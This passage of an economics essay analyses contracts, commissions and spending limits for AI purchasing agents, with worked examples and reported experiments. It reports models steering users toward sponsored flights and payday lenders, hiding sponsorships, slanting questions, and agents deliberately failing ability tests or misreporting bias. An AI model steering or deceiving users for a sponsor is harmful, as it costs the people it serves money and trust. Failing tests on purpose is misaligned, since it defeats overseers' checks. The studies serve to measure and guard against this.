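Gottlieb and Moreira consider a harder case, in which the agent privately knows how much its effort improves the odds. An operator might know that its software negotiates well with small shops but is useless with large ones. It could then pose as an operator for which searching is pointless, and skip the search. In their model, agents with poor chances of success get a flat payment, and the best menu sometimes contains only two or three contracts, even though there are infinitely many types of agent, because each further contract would give agents another way to game the menu. This seems a realistic worry for AI purchasing, where the operator has far more data on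 its own success rates than any one client does.

### Repeat orders and the ratchet effect

Suppose the firm orders the same furniture twice under the same market condition. If the firm can commit to its terms for both orders in advance, Laffont and Martimort show that it should use the one-order menu twice. Its average total cost is then $3,640.

As in the paper example, the firm will be tempted to renegotiate. After a first purchase at $1,800, it could save $80 on the second order by paying for a full search.

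If the firm can't commit, an easy-market operator that picks the fixed-price contract reveals that the market is easy, so the firm offers $1,500 for the second order and leaves it no profit. If the operator instead buys at $1,800, it makes $160 on the first order. The firm then concludes that the market is hard and pays $500 for a second purchase at $1,400, which gives the operator another $320. To get the truth on the first order, the firm must therefore leave the operator $480 instead of $160.

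Economists call this the ratchet effect. Agents hide good results because those results lead to tougher terms. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole analysed the case of central planners who revise a factory's incentives after seeing its performance, in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* mentions salespeople whose bonus depends on beating a quota that the company adjusts to their past sales. A consumer could create the same problem by setting an agent's next spending limit at the last price it paid.

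Paying the $480 up front may not work. The fixed price for the first order would be $1,980, and an operator in the hard market could accept that, buy at $1,400, keep $80 after searching and turn down the second order. Laffont and Tirole (1988) found in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* that under short-term contracts, no first-period scheme gets every type to reveal itself. Many types behave alike, so the principal learns little from their results.

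A long-term contract can do better, even if the parties may renegotiate it, because the firm can pay part of the $480 with the second order. The firm can also choose to learn nothing at first by asking for a purchase at $1,400 in either market and offering the menu only for the second order.

| Arrangement for two orders | Firm's average total cost |
|---|---|
| Firm commits to the same menu twice | $3,640 |
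| Firm may renegotiate, operator reveals the market at once | $3,680 |
| Firm may renegotiate, operator reveals the market on the second order | $3,720 |

Early revelation is cheaper here unless the later business matters more than twice as much as the first order. Laffont and Martimort add that under the best contract, the easy-market operator often reveals itself only some of the time. Gerardi and Maestri find in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* that the firm offers all types the same contract when both sides are extremely patient and a productive agent is unlikely.

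The firm loses only about 1% or 2% of its total cost in this example, but the damage to its information may be worse. If the operator hides an easy market by buying at $1,400 instead of $1,000, the receipts will mislead anyone who uses them to judge the market or the agent.

The ratchet effect also depends on how long the hidden information stays relevant. If market conditions for the next order are unrelated to today's, today's price can't be used to predict the next one, and the operator has no reason to hide a good result. The effect should therefore be weak for prices that change all the time, such as air fares, and stronger for an operator's own efficiency or its long-running supply agreements.

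If the firm can commit to future terms, it can use them to reward good results. Suppose the market has an 80% chance of staying as it was, and the operator can refuse any order that would lose it money. Under the best long-term contract, an operator that reports an easy market on the first order can earn $320 on the second if the market is easy then, compared with $120 if it had reported a hard market. An operator in an easy market has an 80% chance of earning the extra $200, so the promise is worth $160 to it. This equals the rent the firm would otherwise have to pay on the first order, so the promise replaces that rent completely, provided the operator believes the firm.

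### Tian's framework for AI agents

Tian (2026) puts these problems into one general model in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*. In each period, the AI agent privately knows what it can do, what goal it is in effect pursuing, what it believes and how good its information is. It reports to the principal, which decides what the agent may do. The agent then learns more and acts, possibly unseen by the principal. Both sides observe a result, and the principal uses it to set the terms for the next period.

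A purchasing agent might report which suppliers it can negotiate with, receive a spending limit, collect quotes and then buy. The agent can lie in its report and then choose whatever action benefits it most, as the easy-market operator did when it claimed a hard market and then searched less. The contract has to deter these combinations as well as a false report followed by the recommended action.

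Tian identifies three reasons why the principal falls short of the first best.

The information rent is the same as in the furniture example, but extended over time. It depends on how much the agent can infer about later periods from what it knows today. If half of an advantage carries over from each period to the next, a quarter remains after two periods.

The verification rent arises because tests of an AI system are often one-sided. An agent can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one beyond its ability. To keep an agent honest when it can either overstate or understate its ability, the principal must let its profit rise with its ability at one exact rate. When the agent can only understate its ability, its profit must rise *at least* that fast, and the verification rent is any excess, which may be zero. The ordinary information rent remains, because the lie that costs the principal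 money is usually a capable agent posing as a weaker one, which these tests don't prevent.

Hidden action hurts the principal by limiting which plans it can use, rather than by requiring a payment. Some plans would be good for the principal, but no available reward would make the agent carry them out, so the principal has to settle for one the agent will follow. Solving one problem doesn't solve the others, so a principal that knew everything about the agent's abilities and objectives could still face hidden action.

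These results give a reason to widen an agent's authority in stages. Suppose a firm that knew everything about an agent would let it spend $1,000 per order without approval, but hidden information makes $600 the best limit at the start. In Tian's simplest case, the gap between the two limits shrinks by a constant proportion. If half of the agent's initial advantage carries over each time, the limit rises to $800, $900 and then $950. This makes sense even if the firm learns nothing about the agent along the way. Restricting authority early reduces the rent on what the agent knew when it accepted the contract, and that knowledge gradually goes out of date.

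Hidden action can stop the process sooner. If the agent's incentives are only strong enough for it to use a limit of up to $850 properly, the limit should stay at $850 however long the relationship lasts. Tian's result also doesn't imply that authority must always rise, because an agent's abilities and objectives can change, for example after a model update.

OpenAI plans a similar arrangement for ChatGPT Wallet, in which users first approve every purchase and may later set only general limits. Greater authority is a convenient reward for an operator that earns more when its agent handles more purchases, and software can enforce the limits automatically. Unlike a spending limit that drops to match the last price paid, the prospect of greater authority gives the operator a reason to show good results.

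However, Tian assumes that the principal commits to the whole plan at the start. A firm that promises more authority and then uses good results to demand lower fees brings back the ratchet effect. Tian finds that better monitoring never hurts a principal that can choose how to use the evidence, but that using all of the evidence may be a mistake because doing so changes how the agent behaves. In the furniture example, the firm would do best to promise not to use the first receipt to change the second order's terms.

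Comparing reports from two operators that search the same market can also help, because each report is evidence about the other. Tian shows that strong enough rewards for agreement can make lying unprofitable when there are only a few types. Small exaggerations are harder to deter when the market condition can take any value. If the firm covers whatever a full search would cost, overstating the condition by $10 earns an operator almost $10, while a smooth penalty that grows with the square of the error is very small for an error of that size. Even if both operators report the market condition honestly, they may both search too little.

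## Agents that sellers and platforms also pay

A secret rebate from the seller would undermine the furniture contracts. Many commercial agents will receive similar payments, such as Meta's planned fee on sales through Muse. An agent paid this way works for both the user and the sellers, and it may be the only party that knows what each seller pays.

### What it costs to outbid a commission

Suppose two equally good vacuum cleaners are each worth $100 to the user. One costs $60 and the other $75, and the seller of the more expensive one pays the agent $10 per sale. If the user pays the agent nothing, the agent buys the more expensive one, and the user gains $25 instead of $40.

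She could offer the agent a share s of her gain. It then earns 40s from the cheaper cleaner and 25s + 10 from the dearer one, so it buys the cheaper one only if

40s ≥ 25s + 10, or s ≥ 2/3.

That leaves her about $13.30, so she would rather be steered. The share is expensive because it applies to her whole gain of $40, but the agent's choice affects only $15 of it. At these prices, sharing is worthwhile only if the commission is less than about $5.60.

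A bonus works better. If she pays the agent a $10 bonus for any purchase at $60 or less, the agent no longer gains by steering her, and she keeps $30. This assumes that the agent acts in her interest when it earns the same either way. But she has to know that $60 is attainable. With a limit of $55, the agent can't earn the bonus, so it steers her as before. With a limit of $75, it buys the more expensive cleaner and collects both the bonus and the commission.

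| What the user pays the agent | Price of the purchase | Agent receives | User keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $75 | $10 | $25 |
| Two thirds of her gain | $60 | $26.67 | $13.33 |
| $10 for a price up to $60 | $60 | $10 | $30 |
| $10 for a price up to $55 | $75 | $10 | $25 |
| $10 for a price up to $75 | $75 | $20 | $15 |

The agent's incentive to steer the user depends largely on how the commission varies between sellers. If both sellers pay 5% of the price, the agent gets $3 from one and $3.75 from the other. Giving the agent 5% of the user's gain is then enough to stop the steering, and she keeps $38. If every seller pays the same flat fee, the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. It still earns more when the user buys something than when she buys nothing, so she shouldn't rely on it to tell her that her old vacuum cleaner is good enough.

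### Several principals, one agent

Economists call it common agency when several principals independently try to influence the same agent. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) prove that the principals together always pay the lowest possible cost for whatever the agent ends up doing. But the agent's action is efficient only if the principals could have achieved the first best by colluding.

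The vacuum cleaner example meets this condition if everybody can see both products, because colluding principals could tell the agent which one to buy. Suppose the seller of the more expensive vacuum can pay at most $10. Buying the cheaper one is worth $15 more to the user, so she can outbid the seller with the $10 bonus. The result is efficient and the seller pays nothing, but the user has paid $10 for something the agent would have done for free if the seller had not offered a commission.

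This solution fails when only the agent knows what is on sale, because the user can't specify the purchase she is bidding for. She also can't rely on the simple form of the revelation principle. The agent's best answer to one principal depends on what the others have offered, so asking it for its type may not be enough.

A companion article on auctions by Bernheim and Whinston (1986) distinguishes cases in which several parties voluntarily give one agent the right to decide for them. This could happen if competing shops all hired the same company's AI sales agent. In *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion*, Bernheim and Whinston (1985) model firms that independently choose their marketing agents, prices and payment schemes. In one equilibrium, the firms share an agent and all charge the price a cartel would choose. This is only one of the possible equilibria, but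 it shows that a shared agent could hurt buyers without favouring any particular seller.

### Side contracts and commissioned advice

A commission can also reward an agent for withholding information. Jean Tirole's 1986 article *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* models a principal, a worker and a supervisor who sometimes finds proof of the worker's productivity. The worker may offer the supervisor a side contract, a private deal to hide the proof.

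Suppose the firm in the paper example now buys from an outside supplier whose cost is $2 or $4 a pack, and the firm's purchasing agent sometimes finds proof that the cost is $2. A low-cost supplier usually earns a rent of $8, but if the firm has the proof, it pays only $16 for 8 packs and the supplier earns no rent. The supplier would therefore pay up to $8 to suppress the proof, so the firm has to offer the agent at least $8 to hand it over and saves nothing from the discovery.

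Side contracts are less of a threat when they are hard to carry out. If the supplier has to spend $2 for every dollar that reaches the agent, a reward of $4 is enough to get the proof, and the firm saves the other $4. A bribe to a human buyer may lose much of its value because it is risky and no court will enforce it, but a commission to an AI operator can be an ordinary contract that software settles on every sale. Legal duties of loyalty would help partly by making such deals riskier.

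*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani, 2012) studies commissions in markets where customers depend on advice, such as retail finance. Sellers compete for the recommendation of an adviser who also cares to some extent about whether the product suits the customer. That concern might come from conscience, legal liability or fear of losing business. For example, an operator will turn down a $10 commission for steering a user to the more expensive vacuum cleaner if it expects to lose at least $10 of future business by doing so. But it will lose that business only if users notice the steering, and Project Deal gives reason to doubt that they would.

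Inderst and Ottaviani also found that commissions can make a market more efficient by steering advice towards products that are cheaper to supply. At equal prices, a seller with lower costs has a larger margin and can afford a larger commission. Disclosure rules and caps on commissions can weaken this effect and make the market less efficient. In the vacuum cleaner example, though, the larger margin may come from the higher price rather than lower costs.

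*How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012) compares wary customers with naive ones. Suppose one agent charges a user $10 and accepts no commissions, while another is free but steers her toward sellers that pay it commissions. The first leaves her $30 better off after the fee, and the second $25. If she doesn't expect steering, she thinks the free agent will leave her $40 better off, so she chooses it. Honest operators can therefore lose customers to dishonest ones even when users would be better off paying.

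### Models instructed to favour a sponsor

The commission goes to the operator that instructs a language model, not to the model. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models handle the resulting conflict between the operator's interests and the user's. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant. Its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, encouraged but did not require it to favour a few randomly chosen sponsoring airlines. It had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

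Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. The models gave the sponsored recommendation to users who seemed well off 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for users who seemed poor.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 mentioned a sponsored alternative in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the setting, and Grok 4.1 Fast almost always did. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. But when models mentioned the alternative, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and they left out the price 21% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, though relatively good at resisting sponsors, always included the price but did not disclose the sponsorship in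 at least 95% of these cases.

The size of the commission had little consistent effect. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80. So the two-thirds calculation describes the operator, which compares the commission with its other income before deciding what to put in the system prompt, but it describes the model poorly.

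If models respond to instructions more than to money, the operator or the user might be able to instruct them not to steer. Wu and colleagues tested an operator instruction to act only in the customer's interest. It reduced sponsored recommendations in many models, though often not to zero. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in most cases, sometimes over 90% of the time.

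### A short instruction from the user

Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment with twelve models, ten of them open-weight models and the other two GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They then added one of four short instructions to the user's message, with these results:

| Instruction added by the user | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
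|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last instruction combined the table with a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. The rule was almost as effective without the table, so it probably accounts for most of the effect, although the paper's title credits the table. Like the $10 bonus, the rule replaces a vague request for a good purchase with a test based on price.

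The experiment was easier than many real purchases because both flights were already on the list given to the model, so the user didn't need to know what price was attainable. If an operator removes the cheaper flight before the model sees the list, a table of the remaining flights won't show it. "Cheapest acceptable" is also a poor instruction for someone who cares about legroom or a reliable airline, unless they say so.

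The baseline share of sponsored recommendations is uncertain because it depends on which model grades the replies. Maier and colleagues had three models grade the same replies from the open models and got shares of 47%, 65% and 71%. With the table instruction, the share was below 2% according to all three graders.

In another of Wu and colleagues' experiments, a user with serious money problems asked for advice, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude Opus 4.5 recommended them in at most 1% of trials, while the other nine models did so in at least 60%. In the replication, the ten open models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 trials and the two OpenAI models in all 200.

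Maier and colleagues argue that a short instruction won't help here, because somebody in financial distress cannot compare offers. This is plausible, but they tested the four instructions only on flights. Asking the model to list alternatives to a loan might work too, if the user thought to do so.

These experiments measure what models do when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor, not how often operators ask. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) say they know of only one audit of real chatbot advertising. It found that ChatGPT showed advertisements below its answer and kept them separate from it.

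### Whether people resist, and what labels do

Steering is profitable only if users follow the advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 e-book readers in the United States each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. A random fifth of the books shown were sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

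| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

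A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion score zero.

Participants chose sponsored books much more often when the chatbot was told to persuade them, but replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. They were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had raised doubts about the alternatives or described them flatly. Its praise of the sponsored books was less closely associated with their choices. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the association may not be causal. But it may explain why labels had so little effect, since readers can't learn from a label on one book that the chatbot is underselling the rest.

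The label and the warning together lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the standard errors, the effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may still make a difference. The two groups compared were also tested a few weeks apart, because the labelled group was in the second experiment. Even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book, compared with 20% if they chose at random.

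Any loss to the participants is harder to establish. Salvi and colleagues offered each of them $1 instead of the chosen book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. When participants learned which books had been sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. The choice between the book and the dollar is a rough measure of satisfaction, because most participants took the dollar even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average.

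Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice with a right answer. Participants decided how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods, then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. The first fund pays more, whatever happens to the index, for anybody investing 66 units or less per period. The second pays more for everybody else. The experiment randomly determined which fund the adviser would promote:

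| Adviser | Right choices when the adviser promoted the better fund | Right choices when the adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person working for a commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose correctly. The same chatbot could therefore prevent most mistakes or cause many, depending on one line in its instructions. It was also more persuasive than the human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. In a smaller test, people who said they were professional financial advisers did better than the other human advisers, but not as well as the chatbot.

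Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, and this made no detectable difference. But they did not know which fund earned the bonus, so they couldn't tell which way to discount the advice. A user who learns only that her shopping agent "may earn commissions" is in the same position. Telling her that the agent earns $10 from one seller and nothing from another would be more useful, though Salvi and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it would be enough.

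### Steering through the questions an agent asks

An agent can also steer a user through the questions it asks before making a recommendation. Suppose two pairs of headphones have equally good batteries, but pair B is more comfortable and pair A is much better on some other feature. If B is sponsored, the agent can ask whether comfort or battery life matters more. A user who cares mostly about the other feature may truthfully answer "comfort", and an honest recommendation based on that answer will be B.

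*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested whether an agent can steer shoppers to a sponsored product through its choice of question. GPT-6 Sol asked simulated shoppers, whose preferences were fixed in advance, one question each. A separate recommender saw the products and the answer but was not told about the sponsorship. Across 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% of the time when GPT-6 Sol was told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's. Compared with neutral questions, these instructions got the shopper a worse product in 12 cases and a better one in none.

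A milder instruction, which said that the platform benefited from one product but asked the model to remain helpful, changed none of the choices. The experiment therefore shows that an operator could steer choices in this way, but gives no evidence that models do so whenever they are told about a sponsor. The cases were also very simple and similar to each other.

An auditor could easily miss this kind of steering. Another model checked 20 of the manipulated conversations and judged every final recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. It flagged the problem only when asked whether the question had covered the main trade-off between the products. Sponsored questions have already been a commercial product. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, mention the "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions" of the AI search company Perplexity,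 which has reportedly phased them out.

### Why shopping agents penalise sponsored listings

These results seem to conflict with an experiment by Allouah and colleagues. In their mock shop, adding a "Sponsored" tag to a product made AI agents less likely to buy it. If an agent would otherwise have chosen the product 10% of the time, the tag reduced that rate to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

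The most likely explanation is that the models were working for different parties. In the flight experiment, the operator asked the model to favour the sponsors. In the mock shop, the instructions told the model it was a personal shopping assistant helping someone find a good product, and the tag was just part of the shop's page. To a buyer's agent, the tag shows that the seller paid for attention the product may not have earned. Li cites an experiment by Wadi and Ma that varied which party the agent worked for. According to the paper's title, role assignment induces sponsorship bias.

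The experiments with books and funds instead measured how people respond to a persuasive chatbot. An agent could disregard every advertisement it reads on a shop's page and still push its operator's sponsors on the user.

Sponsorship can still be worth buying despite the penalty for the tag, because sellers usually pay for a better position as well. Allouah and colleagues estimate that moving from the bottom row of the page to the top more than makes up for the tag with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and just about makes up for it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A platform can help a product even more by endorsing it. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a 10% chance of selection to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If agents penalize sponsored tags but favor badges, platforms have a reason to sell badges, or to award them to the sellers that pay the highest commissions.

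An agent can discount a listing for being sponsored only if the listing is labeled. Pouryousef and colleagues looked for advertisements in the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI agents call outside tools such as a shop's product search. In November 2026 they found signs of advertising on 579 of 101,363 openly accessible servers (0.57%). This is a lower bound, since a larger number of servers required a login. Of the 6,499 advertisements they collected, 9.3% were explicitly labeled as sponsored. About 65% of the links hid their destination, so an agent would have to open them to find out which shop they led to.

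Web search engines often label all their advertisements in the same way. Here, however, the companies running the tools inserted most of the advertisements whose source could be identified, so persuading a few advertising networks to use labels would not achieve much. Pouryousef and colleagues propose extending the protocol with standard fields for the advertiser, the reason for showing the item, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The user's software could then display this information even if the model left it out of its answer. The proposal depends on tool owners filling in the fields truthfully, although software could check some of them against commission codes in the links.

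### The precedent of Google's advertising exchange

Online advertising used software agents paid by several parties long before chatbots. When someone opens a web page, an automated auction decides which advertisement appears. Google provided tools that advertisers used to buy space, ran the AdX exchange, where the auctions took place, and owned DoubleClick for Publishers, the software that websites used to choose among offers for their space. Google therefore acted for buyers and sellers in the same trade while also running the market.

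On April 17, 2025, a federal court in Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for advertising exchanges and for publishers' software. According to Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025), one policy the court examined, First Look, let bids on Google's exchange, AdX, win before the publishers' software had considered bids from other exchanges, which were sometimes higher. Another, Last Look, let AdX see the best bid from a rival exchange and adjust its own in response.

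A shopping agent could do the same with sellers' offers. Suppose the best rival offer for a vacuum cleaner is $229, and a favoured seller would quote $215 without seeing it. If the agent shows the favoured seller that offer first, the seller can quote $228 and still win. The user pays $13 more, and if she later inspects the offers, she'll see that her agent accepted the lowest one. A last look can also save her a dollar if the favoured seller would otherwise have quoted more than $229. But rivals that expect to be undercut this way have less reason to make a good offer.

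The precedent is limited because the court decided an antitrust case about harm to competition and did not rule that an agent must be loyal to its customers. The court also dismissed a separate claim about the networks that advertisers use, because the government had not properly defined that market. An operator without monopoly power could probably give a favoured seller a last look without breaking the same law.

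The remedy was also narrower than the government wanted. PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) reported that on September 2, 2026, the judge refused to make Google sell AdX or publish the code that makes the final choice among bids. She accepted most of the proposed rules on Google's conduct, with changes set out in a then-sealed opinion. The Justice Department published a proposed final judgment that would forbid Google from bringing back First Look or Last Look. A year earlier, the European Commission had concluded that conduct rules would not be enough, because Google had repeatedly changed its practices in ways that avoided detection but kept their effects.

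## Limits and permissions for an agent whose objective is unknown

A fine or a fee can change what a company like Google does, because the company seeks profit, but it doesn't change a trained model's objective when the model picks a product. In the flight-booking experiments, the size of the commission had little effect on the model's recommendations. An operator that loses money may rewrite the model's instructions or have it retrained, but until then the model will keep choosing as before.

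A user who can't see the agent's objective, or change it by paying the agent, can still limit what the agent may do by setting a maximum price, a list of allowed shops or a deadline. She can also limit what she tells it. "Objective" here means only a consistent pattern in the agent's choices, whatever produces it.

### Delegation without payments

Bengt Holmström started the economic study of such limits in his 1978 doctoral thesis. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) summarises his model. The principal chooses a set of permitted actions, called the delegation set. The agent then learns the relevant facts and takes the permitted action it likes best. No payment depends on its choice. Holmström found conditions under which the best set is a single interval, such as any amount up to $800, and showed that the agent should get more discretion the closer its preferences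 are to the principal's.

Suppose a firm lets an agent arrange repairs to its office equipment. The right amount to spend on a repair is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and only the agent can tell what it is. The agent always wants to spend $200 more than that. The firm's loss is the square of the error, measured in thousands of dollars. An agent with full discretion always spends $200 too much, for a loss of 0.04. A fixed budget of $500 per repair removes the bias but makes no use of what the agent knows, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

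The best rule is a cap of $800. If the right amount is below $600, the agent still overspends by $200. If it is between $600 and $1,000, the agent spends exactly $800, which is at most $200 too much or too little. The expected loss is

0.6 × 0.04 + 0.0053 = 0.0293.

The cap should equal the average right amount for the repairs it affects. A cap of $900 is too high because it affects repairs that should cost between $700 and $1,000, or $850 on average. A cap of $700 is too low because the repairs it affects should cost $750 on average. For an agent that overspends by b, where b is at most 0.5, the rule gives a cap of 1 − b and an expected loss of b² − 4b³/3.

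| Agent's overspending | Best cap | Expected loss with full discretion | Expected loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $900 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| $200 | $800 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| $300 | $700 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| $400 | $600 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| $500 | $500 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

An agent whose objective favors overspending by $500 always spends up to its cap, so the firm effectively has a fixed budget again. Full discretion is worse than the fixed budget once the overspending exceeds about $290.

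People are likely to set these caps too high. The expected loss is 0.035 with a cap of $1,000, which seems a natural limit because it is the most a repair could ever be worth. A good cap sometimes stops the agent from spending enough, and the firm has to accept that.

### When a simple cap is the wrong shape

Banning a middle range of amounts instead, such as everything between $400 and $600, wouldn't help with the repair agent. When it would otherwise have chosen an amount in that range, it would round up about as often as down, so it would overspend by just as much on average and make additional errors.

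Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek published a general test for this in 2008, which *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates. For each possible right amount θ, one calculates

T(θ) = (probability that the right amount is at most θ) × (what the agent would spend at θ − the average right amount up to θ).

If T is strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards throughout, the best delegation set has no gaps. In the repair example, T(θ) = θ²/2 + 0.2θ, which is strictly convex.

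When an agent reacts too little to the facts, a firm can do better by forbidding middle amounts. Suppose the right amount to spend on a repair is between $0 and $1,000, but the agent wants to spend $300 plus 40 cents for every dollar of the right amount, so it always spends between $300 and $700. Its expected loss with full discretion is 0.03. If the firm permits only $250 and $750, the agent picks the lower amount for small repairs and the higher one for large repairs, and the loss falls to 0.021. Without a middle option, the agent has to respond more strongly to what it knows. In 1991, Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano described a case where it is best to permit two separate intervals, and *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) gives more general conditions for this. Such a rule could suit a shopping agent that tends towards the middle of every price range.

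These calculations assume that the firm knows how likely each amount is to be the right one. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops that assumption and finds that a principal can do as well as possible by always permitting one default action, plus a single randomly drawn interval of actions. Software could easily apply a random spending limit, but the limit would be hard to explain to a user whose purchase failed.

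Whether to delegate depends on what the principal knows without the agent. If the firm's own staff can guess the right amount to within $100, their expected loss is only 0.003, and the firm gains nothing by delegating to an agent that overspends by $200. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. It makes sense for a principal to delegate every kind of decision only if the agent's values almost match its own, but it can reasonably delegate one kind to a much less well-aligned agent that knows more. A user could therefore sensibly let an agent choose a dishwasher, which she buys once in ten years, and keep choosing her own groceries.

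### Spending limits and payment mandates

Payment systems for AI agents already use delegation sets, though under other names. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard, in September 2025. The protocol records the user's permission in a mandate, a digitally signed statement that shops and payment companies can check. A user who is present for the purchase signs a cart mandate for particular items at a particular price. To let the agent buy later without her, she signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as a price limit and a deadline. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published the same month, gives the agent a payment token that works for one seller, up to a maximum amount, until an expiry date.

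An intent mandate is a delegation set that the user signs in advance. The repair example suggests setting the mandate's price limit below the most the user would ever pay, with a separate limit for each kind of purchase. The mandate also needs a limit on total spending, because an agent could otherwise get around an $800 cap on each purchase by splitting a $1,000 order in two.

With a cart mandate, by contrast, the user sees the proposed purchase before she accepts it, as she currently does with ChatGPT Wallet. Economists have found that she can do surprisingly well by committing to refuse any offer below a set value. Suppose an agent finds two offers, each equally likely to leave the user better off by anything from $0 to $100, and shows her the worse one because that seller pays a commission. If she accepts whatever she sees, she gains $33 on average. If she commits to refusing anything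 worth less than $41 to her, the agent has to show her the better offer whenever the worse one falls short, and her average gain rises to $55. She would gain $67 on average if she saw both. Jon and Robert Kleinberg proved in 2018 that with a well-chosen threshold, the principal can always get, on average, at least half of what it would get if it saw every offer.

The user has to reject any offer below her threshold, even one that is better than nothing, which is easier for software than for a person. She also has to judge correctly what the offer is worth to her. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe later work by Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart on principals who can't check the value of a proposal and can only permit or ban options in advance. No such rule can guarantee a fixed share of what the principal would get if she could see everything. A user who issues an intent mandate for a product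 she knows little about is in the same position as these principals.

In either case, the signature proves that the user permitted the purchase. It can settle disputes about whether the agent exceeded its authority, but an agent that stays within an $800 limit complies fully with its mandate even if it always spends $200 more than it needs to.

### When the size of the bias is unknown

The firm in the repair example knew that the agent would overspend by $200, but it would have at best a rough idea of how much a new AI agent would overspend. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends the theory to agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown, using the same squared losses.

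Suppose the agent is equally likely to have no bias or to overspend by $400. The average is still $200, but the best cap falls from $800 to about $717. The formula is now

cap = 1 − √(average of b²),

and squaring gives the larger bias more weight. The average of b² equals the square of the average bias plus the variance, so uncertainty about an agent tightens its cap in the same way as a known bias does.

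Resolving uncertainty about the agent's bias helps a firm most when the average bias is already small. A firm that has to keep a badly biased agent close to a fixed budget gains little from knowing the bias more precisely.

Asking the agent whether it is biased doesn't help. Both kinds of agent prefer a higher limit or are indifferent to one, so an agent that overspends by $400 will claim to have no bias.

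### Ability tests

Ability is easier to test than bias, because an agent can hide ability but can't fake it. Bergemann and colleagues use this asymmetry to ask when a firm can learn about an agent's bias from tests of its ability.

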